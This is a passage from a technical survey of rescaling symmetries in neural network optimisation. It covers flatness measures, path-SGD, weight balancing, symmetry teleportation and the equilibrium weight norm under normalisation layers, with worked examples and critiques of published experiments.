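For this unit, the equilibrium is also the point on the orbit where the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) is smallest. But noise does not always lead to flatter minima. In Ziyin and colleagues' experiments with two-layer linear networks, SGD reached sharper solutions for some data distributions and flatter ones for others. In a matrix factorisation experiment, SGD ended close to the predicted equilibrium, while gradient descent from the same starting point ended about an order of magnitude away.

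The drift stops if the network fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. C stays at the value it has reached, which still depends on the initialisation.

### The test on VGG-16

Kunin and colleagues tested their formulas on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Each run lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 256. Across runs, they used step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01 and four values of weight decay.

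They count 8,323 rescaling symmetries among 18,067,464 parameters, which appears to be too many. Their total includes the three colour channels of the input, which have no incoming weights to rescale. It also counts the outputs of the last convolutional layer a second time, as 2,048 separate values, but a convolutional channel applies the same weights at every position in an image and so can be rescaled only as a whole. Counting one rescaling per hidden channel or unit gives 4,224 + 2,048 = 6,272. By either count, rescaling accounts for less than one direction in 2,000.

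During training, a modified optimiser recorded the squared lengths of the batch gradients. Kunin and colleagues then predicted C from its initial value, reduced by weight decay, and a sum of the recorded gradient terms, with older terms reduced in the same way. The predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly, both for whole layers and for individual channels.

This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the prediction uses gradients from the same training run and the step-by-step formula above is exact for SGD without momentum. The test confirms that the continuous approximation is accurate, but it doesn't show that C can be predicted before training.

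The experiment is more informative about the relative size of the effects. With strong weight decay, the differences between layers shrank exponentially to zero, whereas with little or none they followed complicated paths. The first part of the prediction explains why. For a step size of 0.1, it gives these values after 100 epochs:

| Weight decay λ | Share of the initial C that remains |
|---|---|
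| 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 46% |
| 0.0005 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.04% |

With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, about 92% would remain. Small changes to ordinary training settings can therefore determine whether the initialisation still matters at the end of training.

Kunin and colleagues also tested momentum coefficients of 0.9 and 0.99. In their theory, C then behaves like a damped spring with a driving force. For most common settings, the damping is strong enough to prevent oscillation, and C follows nearly the same path as without momentum but at a different speed.

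### One function with many curvatures

Researchers have often observed that trained networks perform better on new data when the loss is flatter around the minimum they reach. One explanation is that a flat minimum tolerates small errors in the weights, so the network needs less precise information from the training data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) argues that common measures of flatness can't support this explanation, because rescaling the weights changes these measures without changing the network's outputs.

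In the two-weight network, the equivalent minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have largest curvatures of 2 and 100.01. In a general two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². If the Hessian at a minimum is nonzero, a suitable α makes its largest eigenvalue exceed any chosen limit, so even a minimum that generalises well is equivalent to arbitrarily sharp ones. Rescaling can't always make a minimum arbitrarily flat, however. In the two-weight network, the largest curvature is a² + b², which is at least 2 everywhere on the hyperbola ab = 1.

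Flatness can also be measured by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its minimum value, but this measure fails in a different way. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite for every minimum where neither layer is zero, so all such minima count as equally flat. In the two-weight network, the region is a strip around the hyperbola that narrows towards the ends, but so slowly that its area is still infinite.

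Another measure of sharpness is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink the first layer until its norm equals that distance. The highest loss is then at least the loss with the first layer set to zero, where the network's output doesn't depend on its input. Counting the large eigenvalues of the Hessian is also unreliable. If a deep network's Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues, rescaling whole layers can make at least r − n of them arbitrarily large, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for sharpness measured in a random subspace of the weights.

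Their argument refutes the claim that a sharp minimum, by these measures, must generalise badly. The observed correlation between sharpness and poor generalisation, which Dinh and colleagues acknowledge, can still hold because training doesn't reach points on an orbit at random and may never reach the sharp ones. Small steps nearly conserve C, so ordinary initialisations don't lead to extremely unbalanced weights. With large steps, gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. For η = 0.1 this limit is 20, so gradient descent would move away from (10, 0.1) after almost any disturbance.

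### Measuring flatness without the symmetry

In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) remove the rescaling symmetry before comparing networks by choosing one standard network from each orbit. Starting with the first layer, they divide each hidden unit's incoming weights by their length and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. They also fix the overall size of the last layer, since it doesn't affect which class gets the highest score. Each hidden unit's incoming weights then lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the product of these spheres is the "toroid" of the title.

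They trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each combination they used three training methods: SGD with momentum, a variant designed to find flatter minima, and SGD from a starting point designed to produce poor generalisation. All the networks reached a training error below 1%. To measure flatness, they multiplied each weight by 1 plus random noise and recorded how much the training error rose. The variant designed for flatness gave the flattest solutions and the lowest test errors, SGD with momentum came next, and the bad starting points gave the sharpest solutions and the highest test errors.

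This measure of flatness doesn't need the normalisation, because multiplying each weight by a random factor has the same effect on the network before and after rescaling. In the two-weight network, noise with relative size σ changes the product from ab to ab(1 + σz₁)(1 + σz₂), where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal random numbers, so the effect depends only on ab. The correlation in these experiments is therefore not the artefact that Dinh and colleagues described. It is still only a correlation, though, and the three training methods behind it also differ in other ways.

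Normalisation matters more for comparing two solutions. Pittorino and colleagues also reordered the hidden units of one network to match those of the other, and measured the training error along the shortest path between the two networks. Matching the units lowered the barriers on these paths. Normalisation had little effect on barrier height, but it changed the distances and the shape of the paths, which became flatter near the flatter solution. After both matching and normalisation, flatter solutions were closer together than sharp ones. For VGG-16, direct paths between even the flattest solutions still had barriers of about 20% training error, but paths with one optimised bend reduced them to below 0.1%.

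Choosing a standard network makes the comparison consistent, but the choice is a convention, and the curvature depends on it. If the target in the two-weight network is 3 instead of 1, the largest curvature is 10 in the standard form (1, 3) and 6 in the balanced form (√3, √3).

Several newer papers replace the weight space with its quotient, a space in which each orbit is a single point. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this is the right space for studying local geometry. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) compares the rescalings to gauge symmetries in physics, where different mathematical descriptions represent the same physical state, and separates the coordinates that affect the network from those that don't. For the two-weight network, we can use p = ab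 as the coordinate that affects the network and ½ ln(a/b) as the one that doesn't. In terms of p, the loss is ½(p − 1)², which has curvature 1 at its minimum regardless of where the weights are on the hyperbola.

The table compares the measures for two equivalent minima of the two-weight network.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
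| Area of the region with loss below 0.01 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Average loss with 10% relative noise | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Largest eigenvalue after rescaling to a = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Curvature with respect to ab | 1 | 1 |

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measures how evenly they are spread after dividing them by their sum. Rescaling can change the entropy of the full Hessian, even though it doesn't change the entropy of each layer's block, which is only multiplied by a constant. For example, in a network with one input equal to 1, one hidden unit and two outputs with targets 1 and 0, an incoming weight of 1 and outgoing weights (1, 0) give non-zero eigenvalues of 2 and 1. Rescaling the weights to 2 and (½, 0) changes these eigenvalues to 4.25 and 4, which are much closer to equal.

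In *On the geometry of flat minima*, Josz (2025) deliberately keeps flatness dependent on the weights. Josz defines flatness by how much the function can vary within a small distance of a point, and looks for the flattest points on each set of minima. For the two-weight network, these are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The definition also works where a ReLU network has no Hessian. Assigning each orbit the flatness of its flattest point again gives a measure that doesn't depend on rescaling.

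Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, mathematically connects generalisation to flatness on the quotient, measured by the trace of the Hessian there. Defining this trace requires a choice of how to measure distances on the quotient. For a network that fits all its training data, a small trace limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs. This limits the error on new data, provided that most new inputs are close to training inputs and the network is linear around each one. These are strong conditions for high-dimensional data such as images.

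Miyagawa's experiments are small, using two-layer ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. In one test, 28 of 32 networks fitted the data, and all 28 had errors well below the theoretical limit. This is consistent with the theorem, but a loose limit is little help in predicting which of two networks will generalise better. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance under rescaling as desirable but not essential, since large networks have other ways of representing the same function, and invariance alone doesn't make a measure useful.

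Miyagawa also proves that if SGD is stable at a solution, the trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size. But this bound applies to SGD steps taken on the quotient, and ordinary SGD changes the weights themselves. In the two-weight network, one ordinary gradient step changes the product ab by about −ηr(a² + b²). Whether the step overshoots therefore depends on the position along the hyperbola, which does not affect invariant measures. These measures are suitable for comparing the functions that networks have learned, but the largest safe step size depends on the ordinary Hessian.

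## Choosing a point on the rescaling orbit: path-SGD, balancing and teleportation

All the points on a rescaling orbit compute the same function, but gradient descent makes different progress from each of them. Path-SGD changes the update rule so that the position on the orbit doesn't matter. Balancing methods move the weights to a standard point on the orbit, and teleportation moves them to a point where the loss is steeper. None of these methods adds a term to the loss, so the loss keeps its symmetry and its flat manifolds. Balancing after every step does break the symmetry in the training procedure, because it picks one point on each orbit.

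### Same function, different gradients

In the two-weight network, the gradient of ½(ab − 1)² has length |ab − 1|√(a² + b²). Among points with the same product, it is smallest where a and b are equal in size, and it grows without limit as they become unequal. Writing r for ab − 1, one gradient step of size η changes the product to

ab − ηr(a² + b²) + η²r²ab.

The table applies this to three points with ab = 2, where the loss is 0.5.

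| Start (a, b) | Gradient norm | Product after a step of 0.1 | Loss after that step | Step size that gives ab = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (√2, √2) | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.19 | 0.293 |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.52 | 0.14 | 0.219 |
| (20, 0.1) | 20.00 | −37.98 | 760 | 0.0025 |

With a step size of 0.1, the slightly steeper start at (2, 1) does better than the balanced one, but the very steep start does far worse. With the right step size for each start, all three reach a minimum in one step. If an experiment compares starting points at a shared step size, we can therefore attribute to position a gain that a better step size would also have given.

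A real network has many hidden units that share one step size, so rescaling can speed up training in a way that tuning the step size can't. Suppose we train two copies of the two-weight network with the same step size, one near (1, 1) and the other near (10, 0.1). Their largest curvatures are 2 and 100, so the step size has to stay below 0.02. At 0.01, the first copy's error shrinks by only 2% per step. If we balance the second copy, both curvatures are 2, and a step size of 0.5 removes nearly all of both errors in one step.

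### Path-SGD: an update that ignores the scale

An update rule does not depend on the position on the orbit if rescaling and then taking a step gives the same weights as taking a step and then rescaling. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states this condition for general symmetry groups, requiring that the update transform in the same way as the weights. Gradient descent meets the condition for rotations but not for rescalings. A rescaling that multiplies a unit's incoming weights by c divides their gradient by c, whereas the update should be multiplied by c.

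*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) fixes this by measuring the size of a step differently. A path runs from an input to an output through the layers, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies one weight on the path and divides the next by the same factor, so the value doesn't change. The path norm is the square root of the sum of the squared path values. The two-weight network has only one path, so its path norm is |ab|.

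Ideally, each step would lower the loss as much as possible for a given change in the path values. That is hard to compute for all the weights together, so Neyshabur and colleagues solve for each weight as if the others stayed fixed. The result is simple:

1. Square every weight.
2. Run one forward pass with the squared weights, which gives each unit the sum of the squared values of all partial paths leading to it. A backward pass does the same for the partial paths leading from it to the outputs.
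3. For a weight from unit u to unit v, multiply the forward sum at u by the backward sum at v. Call the result γ.
4. Divide the weight's gradient by γ and take the step.

The networks in the paper's handwritten-digit experiments have about 125 billion paths, but these passes take no more computation than one extra training example. With batches of 100, that adds about 1% to the running time.

To see why the rule works, multiply a unit's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. For an incoming weight, γ falls by a factor of c² and the gradient by a factor of c, so the step grows by a factor of c, as it should. (The printed proof has the gradient staying the same, which is a slip, but the theorem is correct.)

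In the two-weight network, γ is b² for the weight a and a² for the weight b. One step therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, 1 − ηr/(ab). A step with η = 0.1 leads from (2, 1) to (1.9, 0.95) and from (20, 0.1) to (19, 0.095). The product ab is 1.805 in both cases.

Path-SGD never changes the ratio a/b, so it doesn't balance the network. From (20, 0.1), it converges to about (14.1, 0.071), which is just as unbalanced. The starting point still determines where on the flat manifold training ends. Invariance to rescaling also doesn't prevent bad steps in general. From (0.01, 0.01), where the only path has a tiny value, one update with step size 0.1 leads to about (10, 10), and rescaling the starting point would not help.

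Neyshabur and colleagues tested path-SGD on four image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. They compared ordinary random initialisation with an unbalanced version of the same weights. To unbalance a network, they picked a hidden unit at random 2,000 times, each time multiplying its incoming weights by 10 times a random factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. SGD and AdaGrad, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, did so badly from the unbalanced start that many of their error curves fell outside the plots. The curves for path-SGD were identical from both starts, as the theorem implies.

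The balanced start is the more useful test because the unbalanced one is artificial. From the balanced start, path-SGD often reached a given error sooner than SGD or AdaGrad. Its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, although SGD was slightly better on CIFAR-100. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, path-SGD converged much faster on every dataset except MNIST.

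Path-SGD did not show the same gains in a later comparison. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, reimplemented it for an autoencoder on MNIST and left its results out of their plots because they were so poor. Neyshabur (2015), in *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks*, had put path-SGD and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using statistics from the current batch, in one framework.

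### Balancing after every step

Stock and colleagues use ordinary SGD, but after each step they move the weights along their orbit to the point where the sum of squared weights is smallest. Their algorithm, ENorm, goes through the hidden layers in order. For each unit, it computes the norm L of the incoming weights and the norm R of the outgoing weights. It multiplies the incoming weights by √(R/L) and divides the outgoing weights by the same number, so both norms become √(LR).

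In the two-weight network, this moves (20, 0.1) to (√2, √2) immediately. In a deeper network, balancing one layer disturbs the balance of the layer before it, so the algorithm has to cycle through the layers repeatedly. Stock and colleagues prove that the cycles converge to a unique point on the orbit if every hidden unit has both an incoming and an outgoing connection. During training they run only one cycle per SGD step and rescale the stored momentum along with the weights.

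This is similar to fixing coordinates in a molecule. The loss is still symmetric, but the weights can no longer drift along the orbit. Weight decay also balances the layers, but it does so slowly and changes the function. One step of SGD without momentum barely changes a unit's balance, so ENorm makes only small corrections after the first few cycles.

ENorm accesses far less data than batch normalisation because it works on weights rather than on the outputs of units. Stock and colleagues count 12 million numbers accessed per step for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, compared with 636 million for batch normalisation at a batch size of 256. Reducing the running time by the same factor would require specialised GPU code, which they did not write.

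The table gives their test accuracies in percent for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Group normalisation is an alternative to batch normalisation that doesn't depend on the batch size. The plain and ENorm networks also have a single batch normalisation layer at the end.

| Batch size | Plain | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation | ENorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 66.20 | 68.01 | 68.94 | 69.70 |
| 64 | 68.60 | 69.38 | 68.90 | 70.10 |
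| 128 | 69.20 | 70.83 | 70.69 | 71.03 |
| 256 | 69.58 | 71.37 | 70.64 | 71.14 |

ENorm improves on the plain network by 1.5 to 3.5 points, and does best relative to batch normalisation when batches are small. The gain was much smaller for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where ENorm reached 89.31%, the plain network 88.94% and batch normalisation 90.32%. Combining ENorm with batch normalisation gave 91.35%, the best result in that comparison.

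ENorm failed on the deeper ResNet-50. It can't handle skip connections that pass a layer's input on unchanged, because these connections tie the scales of different layers together. Stock and colleagues replaced them with learned connections, which made ResNet-50 hard to train without batch normalisation.

There is also no strong reason to think the point with the smallest weights is the best place to train from. For some experiments, including those on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, Stock and colleagues used a version of their method that deliberately makes the weights larger in later layers. They say their criterion is probably not optimal for convergence.

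### Rescaling once, at initialisation

Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, choose the point using path values instead. Under gradient flow, a weight-dependent matrix they call the path kernel diverts the path values from the steepest descent direction of the loss as a function of those values. Their method, PathCond, looks for a rescaling that brings this matrix as close as possible to a multiple of the identity.

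ResNet-18 has about 10⁵³ paths, so its path kernel is too large to write down. Lebeurrier and colleagues replace it with a smaller matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and use only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. Each entry is essentially the γ of path-SGD, with extra paths that start at hidden units to account for biases. Their criterion amounts to minimising the ratio of the arithmetic mean of these entries to their geometric mean, which makes them as equal as rescaling allows. PathCond moves the weights to a point where the values of γ are similar, so that plain gradient descent roughly matches path-SGD, which divides each weight's gradient by its γ.

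The algorithm computes the entries in one backward pass. It then adjusts one hidden unit at a time by solving a quadratic equation, usually finishing in fewer than ten rounds. In tests on CIFAR-10 networks, it took between 22% and 103% of the time of one training epoch, and it runs only once.

For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, PathCond reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs than the usual initialisation, while ENorm gave no improvement. With a convolutional network, PathCond reached a best test accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% for both the usual initialisation and ENorm.

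All the methods in these comparisons used the same step size of 0.001. Lebeurrier and colleagues report that the advantage is largest at small step sizes and shrinks as the step size grows. Part of the speed-up may therefore come from larger gradients, which have an effect similar to that of a larger step size. PathCond matters most when the layers have very different widths or the initial weights are unusually small. In a network with equal widths and standard initialisation, the entries are already almost equal, so there is little to correct. The main experiments cover only SGD, and the paper leaves Adam and transformers to future work.

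### Teleportation

Lebeurrier and colleagues show that, on toy examples, several criteria give the same point on the orbit, including smallest weights, smallest gradient and lowest maximum curvature. For the two-weight network, this is the balanced point. Symmetry teleportation, which Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, instead moves towards the largest gradient.

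The algorithm runs ordinary gradient descent, except at a few scheduled moments. At those moments it

1. writes the symmetry transformation in terms of adjustable numbers,
2. changes these numbers by gradient ascent to make the gradient of the loss larger,
3. applies the resulting transformation to the weights, and
4. resumes gradient descent from there.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Because these units are invertible, they allow many more moves than rescaling. The algorithm can mix the outputs of a hidden layer with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the outgoing weights, and then solve for incoming weights that produce the mixed outputs. These incoming weights depend on the data, so in minibatch training the loss stays the same only on the batch used to calculate them.

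Teleporting by a rotation of the weights does nothing for the speed of descent, because rotations preserve the length of the gradient.

### When a steeper point helps

The case for teleportation rests on a standard result, the descent lemma. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds β, a gradient step of size η below 2/β lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖².

With η and β fixed, doubling the gradient norm quadruples the guaranteed decrease in loss. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) gives this argument for step sizes up to 1/β.

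Teleportation works well for an elongated bowl such as ½(x² + 100y²). The points (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) both have loss ½, but their gradients have lengths 1 and 10. The largest curvature is 100 everywhere, so a step size of 0.01 is safe at both. With that step size, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step from (0, 0.1), but takes about 460 steps from (1, 0) to shrink the distance to the minimum a hundredfold. Zhao and colleagues prove that one teleportation is enough for convex quadratic functions, because every later point on the gradient flow path also has the largest gradient at its loss level.

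β varies along a rescaling orbit. Near the hyperbola ab = 1, the squared gradient is r²(a² + b²) and the largest curvature is about a² + b², so they grow together. Zhao and colleagues argue that teleportation is bound to help in matrix factorisation because imbalance between the layers speeds up convergence. Imbalance does speed up gradient flow. Near the minimum, the flow that starts at (20, 0.1) reduces the error about 200 times as fast as the flow from a balanced start. But gradient descent takes finite steps, and the largest stable step near the minimum falls by the same factor, from 1 to 0.005. For this network, the steeper point gives no advantage once both step sizes are well chosen.

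Zhao and colleagues also give a condition under which the gradient is still larger T steps after the jump than it would have been without the jump. It is enough that the length of the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved and that the jump multiplies it by at least ((1 + ηK)/(1 − ηK))ᵀ. For ηK = 0.1 and ten steps, the condition requires the jump to make the gradient at least 7.4 times as large. On a rescaling orbit, K grows along with the gradient, which raises the required factor.

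The steepest point on the orbit usually doesn't exist. Mishkin, Bietti and Gower (2024), in *Level Set Teleportation*, prove that for ReLU networks without weight decay the gradient can be made arbitrarily large without changing the loss. Zhao and colleagues stop after about ten ascent steps, so the point they reach depends on the ascent settings as well as the loss.

This also limits the main convergence theorem in the follow-up paper, *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2023), because the theorem assumes that a steepest point exists, which fails for ReLU rescaling. The theorem covers SGD that teleports to the steepest point before every step. It shows that at some step among the first T, the expected squared gradient is small even at the steepest point of the orbit, with a bound that shrinks like 1/√T. Ordinary SGD has exactly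 the same bound, but only for the current point, which is a weaker kind of stationarity.

Both papers by Zhao and colleagues connect teleportation to Newton's method. At a point where the gradient is longest among all points with the same loss, the gradient is an eigenvector of the Hessian. If the Hessian is also invertible, the gradient step and the Newton step point along the same line. *ARO* (2026), which presents an optimiser for large models, repeats this result but notes that the right step length remains unknown. The alignment holds wherever the gradient's length is stationary along the level set, including where it is shortest. On the curve ab = 2, the length is stationary only at (√2, √2) and its mirror image, so the two steps align where the gradient is shortest.

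Mishkin and colleagues work out what teleportation can guarantee for convex losses, when it may use the whole set of points with at most the current loss and not only an orbit:

- With fixed step sizes, it doesn't improve the worst-case rate even for strongly convex losses. For ½‖w‖², for example, all points with the same loss have equally long gradients, so there is nothing to gain.
- For general convex losses, the rate has the same order as without teleportation, but the constant can be worse because a jump may lead far away from the minimum.
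- It does give a strictly faster rate close to the minimum if the Hessian at one point predicts the loss at others to within constant factors, and a line search chooses the step size. Logistic regression satisfies the condition on the Hessian.

The line search matters because it finds the smaller step that a steeper point may need. These results don't cover the loss of a neural network or ½(ab − 1)², because neither is convex.

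### What teleportation gains in practice

In their 2022 experiments on MNIST, Zhao and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and teleported on four minibatches after the first epoch. This made the training loss fall much faster under SGD. The validation loss hardly improved, and it got worse under AdaGrad, because the networks began to overfit earlier. Teleporting before any training gave the worst results of all the schedules. In the 2023 paper, one round of teleportation in the first epoch also sped up training on MNIST with momentum, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam. The teleportation took less time than an epoch of training.

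Mishkin and colleagues ran a stricter test. They tuned the step sizes and used a solver that needs only Hessian-vector products. They also added weight decay, which ensures that a steepest point exists but stops rescaling from being an exact symmetry. On 120 small classification problems, every optimiser they tried solved more problems within a given number of steps when it could teleport.

Other results were less favourable. After ten seconds of computing time, full-batch methods did about as well with teleportation as without it, or slightly worse. On MNIST, teleportation clearly helped a smooth network trained on the full dataset at every step, but it made almost no difference with batches of 128. Results were mixed for ReLU units with full batches, where momentum became unstable and SGD with a line search stalled. Teleporting at initialisation was generally harmful, as Zhao and colleagues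 also found.

In the 2023 paper, Zhao and colleagues also use teleportation to try to improve generalisation, instead of only to find a large gradient. They change either the sharpness of the loss or the curvature of the orbit, which is how strongly the curve of equivalent weights bends. On the hyperbola ab = 1, the orbit's curvature is 0.707 at (1, 1) and 0.002 at (10, 0.1). The orbit bends most at (1, 1), where the loss is also least sharp.

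They trained 100 networks on each of three datasets. Sharpness had correlations of 0.70 to 0.90 with the validation loss, but the orbit's curvature correlated with it only weakly, at −0.05, −0.23 and −0.17. Of these three values, only −0.23 is significant at the 5% level. The effect of curvature was clearer in a direct intervention on CIFAR-10, where teleporting once, at epoch 20, to a point where the orbit bends more lowered the validation loss, and teleporting to a point where it bends less raised it. Teleporting to flatter points helped only slightly. However, the jump preserves the loss only on the batch used to compute it, so it also disturbs the network much as a sudden restart would, which makes the effect of sharpness hard to isolate.

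### Cheaper and learned jumps

Most of the computation in teleportation goes into searching for a good transformation. In the 2022 method, every ascent step requires a pass through the whole network, and the transformations require matrix inverses. *Teleportation With Null Space Gradient Projection for Optimization Acceleration* (2025) avoids these inverses by using a projected gradient, and tests this approach on datasets as large as Tiny-ImageNet and, for language, the Penn Treebank.

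The destination of a teleportation can also be learned. In the 2023 paper, Zhao and colleagues train two small recurrent networks, one to propose an ordinary weight update and the other to propose a symmetry transformation. On random regression problems with 20×20 weight matrices, the pair reduced the loss faster than a learned update alone and needed no search when teleporting. They describe this as a toy experiment. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) studies learned optimisation using networks that take another network's weights as input and are equivariant to its scaling symmetry. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still list teleportation on larger models and more complex tasks as future work, and suggest that learning the destinations might reduce the computation required.

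## Normalisation layers: when a penalty leaves no stationary point

Most large networks contain normalisation layers, which bring the signals passing through them to a standard size. The weights feeding such a layer have a simpler symmetry than those of a ReLU unit, because we can multiply them by any positive number without changing the network's output or having to adjust any other weights. An L2 penalty breaks this symmetry, as it does in deep linear networks, but here it leaves no stationary point. The weights keep moving, and their size settles at a value that depends on the step size and the strength of the penalty.

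### A ray of stationary points

Batch normalisation takes the input z = w·x of a hidden unit, subtracts the mean of z over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the weights w by a positive number c multiplies z, its mean and its standard deviation by c, so the result stays the same. (In practice the symmetry is very slightly inexact, because programs add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.)

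In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list similar symmetries for other normalisation layers. The layers differ in which weights have to scale together. With batch normalisation, each unit's weights can be scaled by a separate factor. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, standardises all the units of a layer together, so the layer's weight matrix can only be scaled as a whole.

The invariance condition is L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. The generator is the weight vector w itself, so the gradient identity becomes

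∇L(w) · w = 0.

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights. If we instead differentiate the condition with respect to w, we get c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), or

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c.

Multiplying the weights by a positive number divides the gradient by that number, so if the gradient is zero at w, it is also zero at every positive multiple of w. Each stationary point therefore lies on a flat ray from the origin. The ray excludes the origin, where the signal is always zero and normalising it would mean dividing zero by zero.

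A loss with two weights shows the geometry:

L(w) = 1 − w₁/‖w‖ = 1 − cos φ,

where φ is the angle between w and the first axis. The minima form the positive half of that axis. At (r, 0) the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 1/r², so the curvature across the ray is 1 at (1, 0), 0.01 at (10, 0) and 100 at (0.1, 0). On the hyperbola ab = 1, the largest curvature never fell below 2. On a ray, the same minimum can be as sharp or as flat as we like.

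### Why the penalty leaves nothing behind

Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss adds λw to the gradient. The dot product of the new gradient with w is

∇L · w + λ‖w‖² = λ‖w‖²,

which is positive for any non-zero w. The gradient of the penalised loss is therefore never zero.

The weak-penalty rule explains why networks with normalisation layers differ from linear networks. In a linear network, the orbit is a hyperbola, and the penalty is stationary along it at a = b. With normalisation, the orbit is a ray along which ‖w‖² keeps falling towards the origin. Shrinking the weights always lowers the penalised loss, so it has no minimum.

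Giving every weight its own coefficient doesn't help, since Σcⱼwⱼ² is also positive whenever the coefficients are positive. The theorem about random coefficients still holds, but there are no stationary points for it to apply to. A penalty minimised at a nonzero norm, such as (λ/2)(‖w‖ − 1)², would work, because it has exactly one minimum on each ray.

### The equilibrium norm

Under gradient flow without a penalty, the norm ‖w‖ stays constant, one of the conservation laws that Kunin and colleagues derived. Weight decay makes the norm shrink exponentially. Finite steps make it grow, because a straight step perpendicular to w always ends further from the origin than it started.

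As in ReLU networks, the batch gradient g is also perpendicular to the generator, which here is w. One step of SGD with weight decay gives w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg, and by Pythagoras' theorem

‖w′‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Let G be the length the gradient would have if we scaled the weights to norm 1, so that ‖g‖ = G/‖w‖. The norm stays the same when decay and growth cancel. For small ηλ this means 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²G²/‖w‖², so

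‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ).

The angle between w and w′ is about η‖g‖/‖w‖, or (η/‖w‖²)G. The factor η/‖w‖² is often called the effective learning rate, because it is the step size for the direction of the weights, and only the direction affects the output. Inserting the equilibrium norm gives an angle of

√(2ηλ) per step.

G cancels, so the turning speed does not depend on it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the direction turns by 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) per step, both in a layer with G = 1, whose equilibrium norm is 3.2, and in a layer with G = 10, whose equilibrium norm is 10.

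The equilibrium is stable because weights that are too large receive small gradients and shrink, while weights that are too small receive large gradients and grow. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Spherical Motion Dynamics* that the norm approaches its equilibrium geometrically if G changes slowly. In the example above, a small deviation shrinks by a factor of e in about 5,000 steps.

The direction keeps turning even after the norm settles. The norm settles only if the gradients don't vanish, and minibatch noise usually keeps them from vanishing. With exact gradients, G would go to zero near a minimum and the norm would keep shrinking. In the two-weight example, descent becomes unstable once ‖w‖² falls below η/2. The direction then moves away from the minimum, the gradient grows, and the norm increases again.

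*Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives an equivalent formula for the equilibrium norm. It concludes that weight decay only corrects for the outward drift that finite steps cause in these weights, and does not regularise them in the usual sense.

### Testing the prediction

Wan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001. The formula predicts an angle of 0.0063 radians per step. With a momentum coefficient α = 0.9, the prediction becomes √(2ηλ/(1 + α)), or 0.0046 radians. In the convolutional layer they show, both the norm and the angle settled close to the predicted values.

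The prediction failed for a standard schedule, which starts at η = 0.1 and divides the step size by ten after 30, 60 and 80 epochs. Each cut lowers the equilibrium norm by a factor of 10^(1/4), or 1.78, but the weights can shrink only as fast as weight decay allows. With momentum, reaching the new norm after the first cut takes at least 58,000 steps, or roughly 12 epochs. Wan and colleagues observed that the angle reached its new value within 15 epochs. After the second cut, it takes at least 580,000 steps, which is longer than the entire training run, and the angle stayed below its predicted value until the end. When they divided the weights by 1.78 at every cut, which doesn't change the network's output, the angle followed the prediction throughout.

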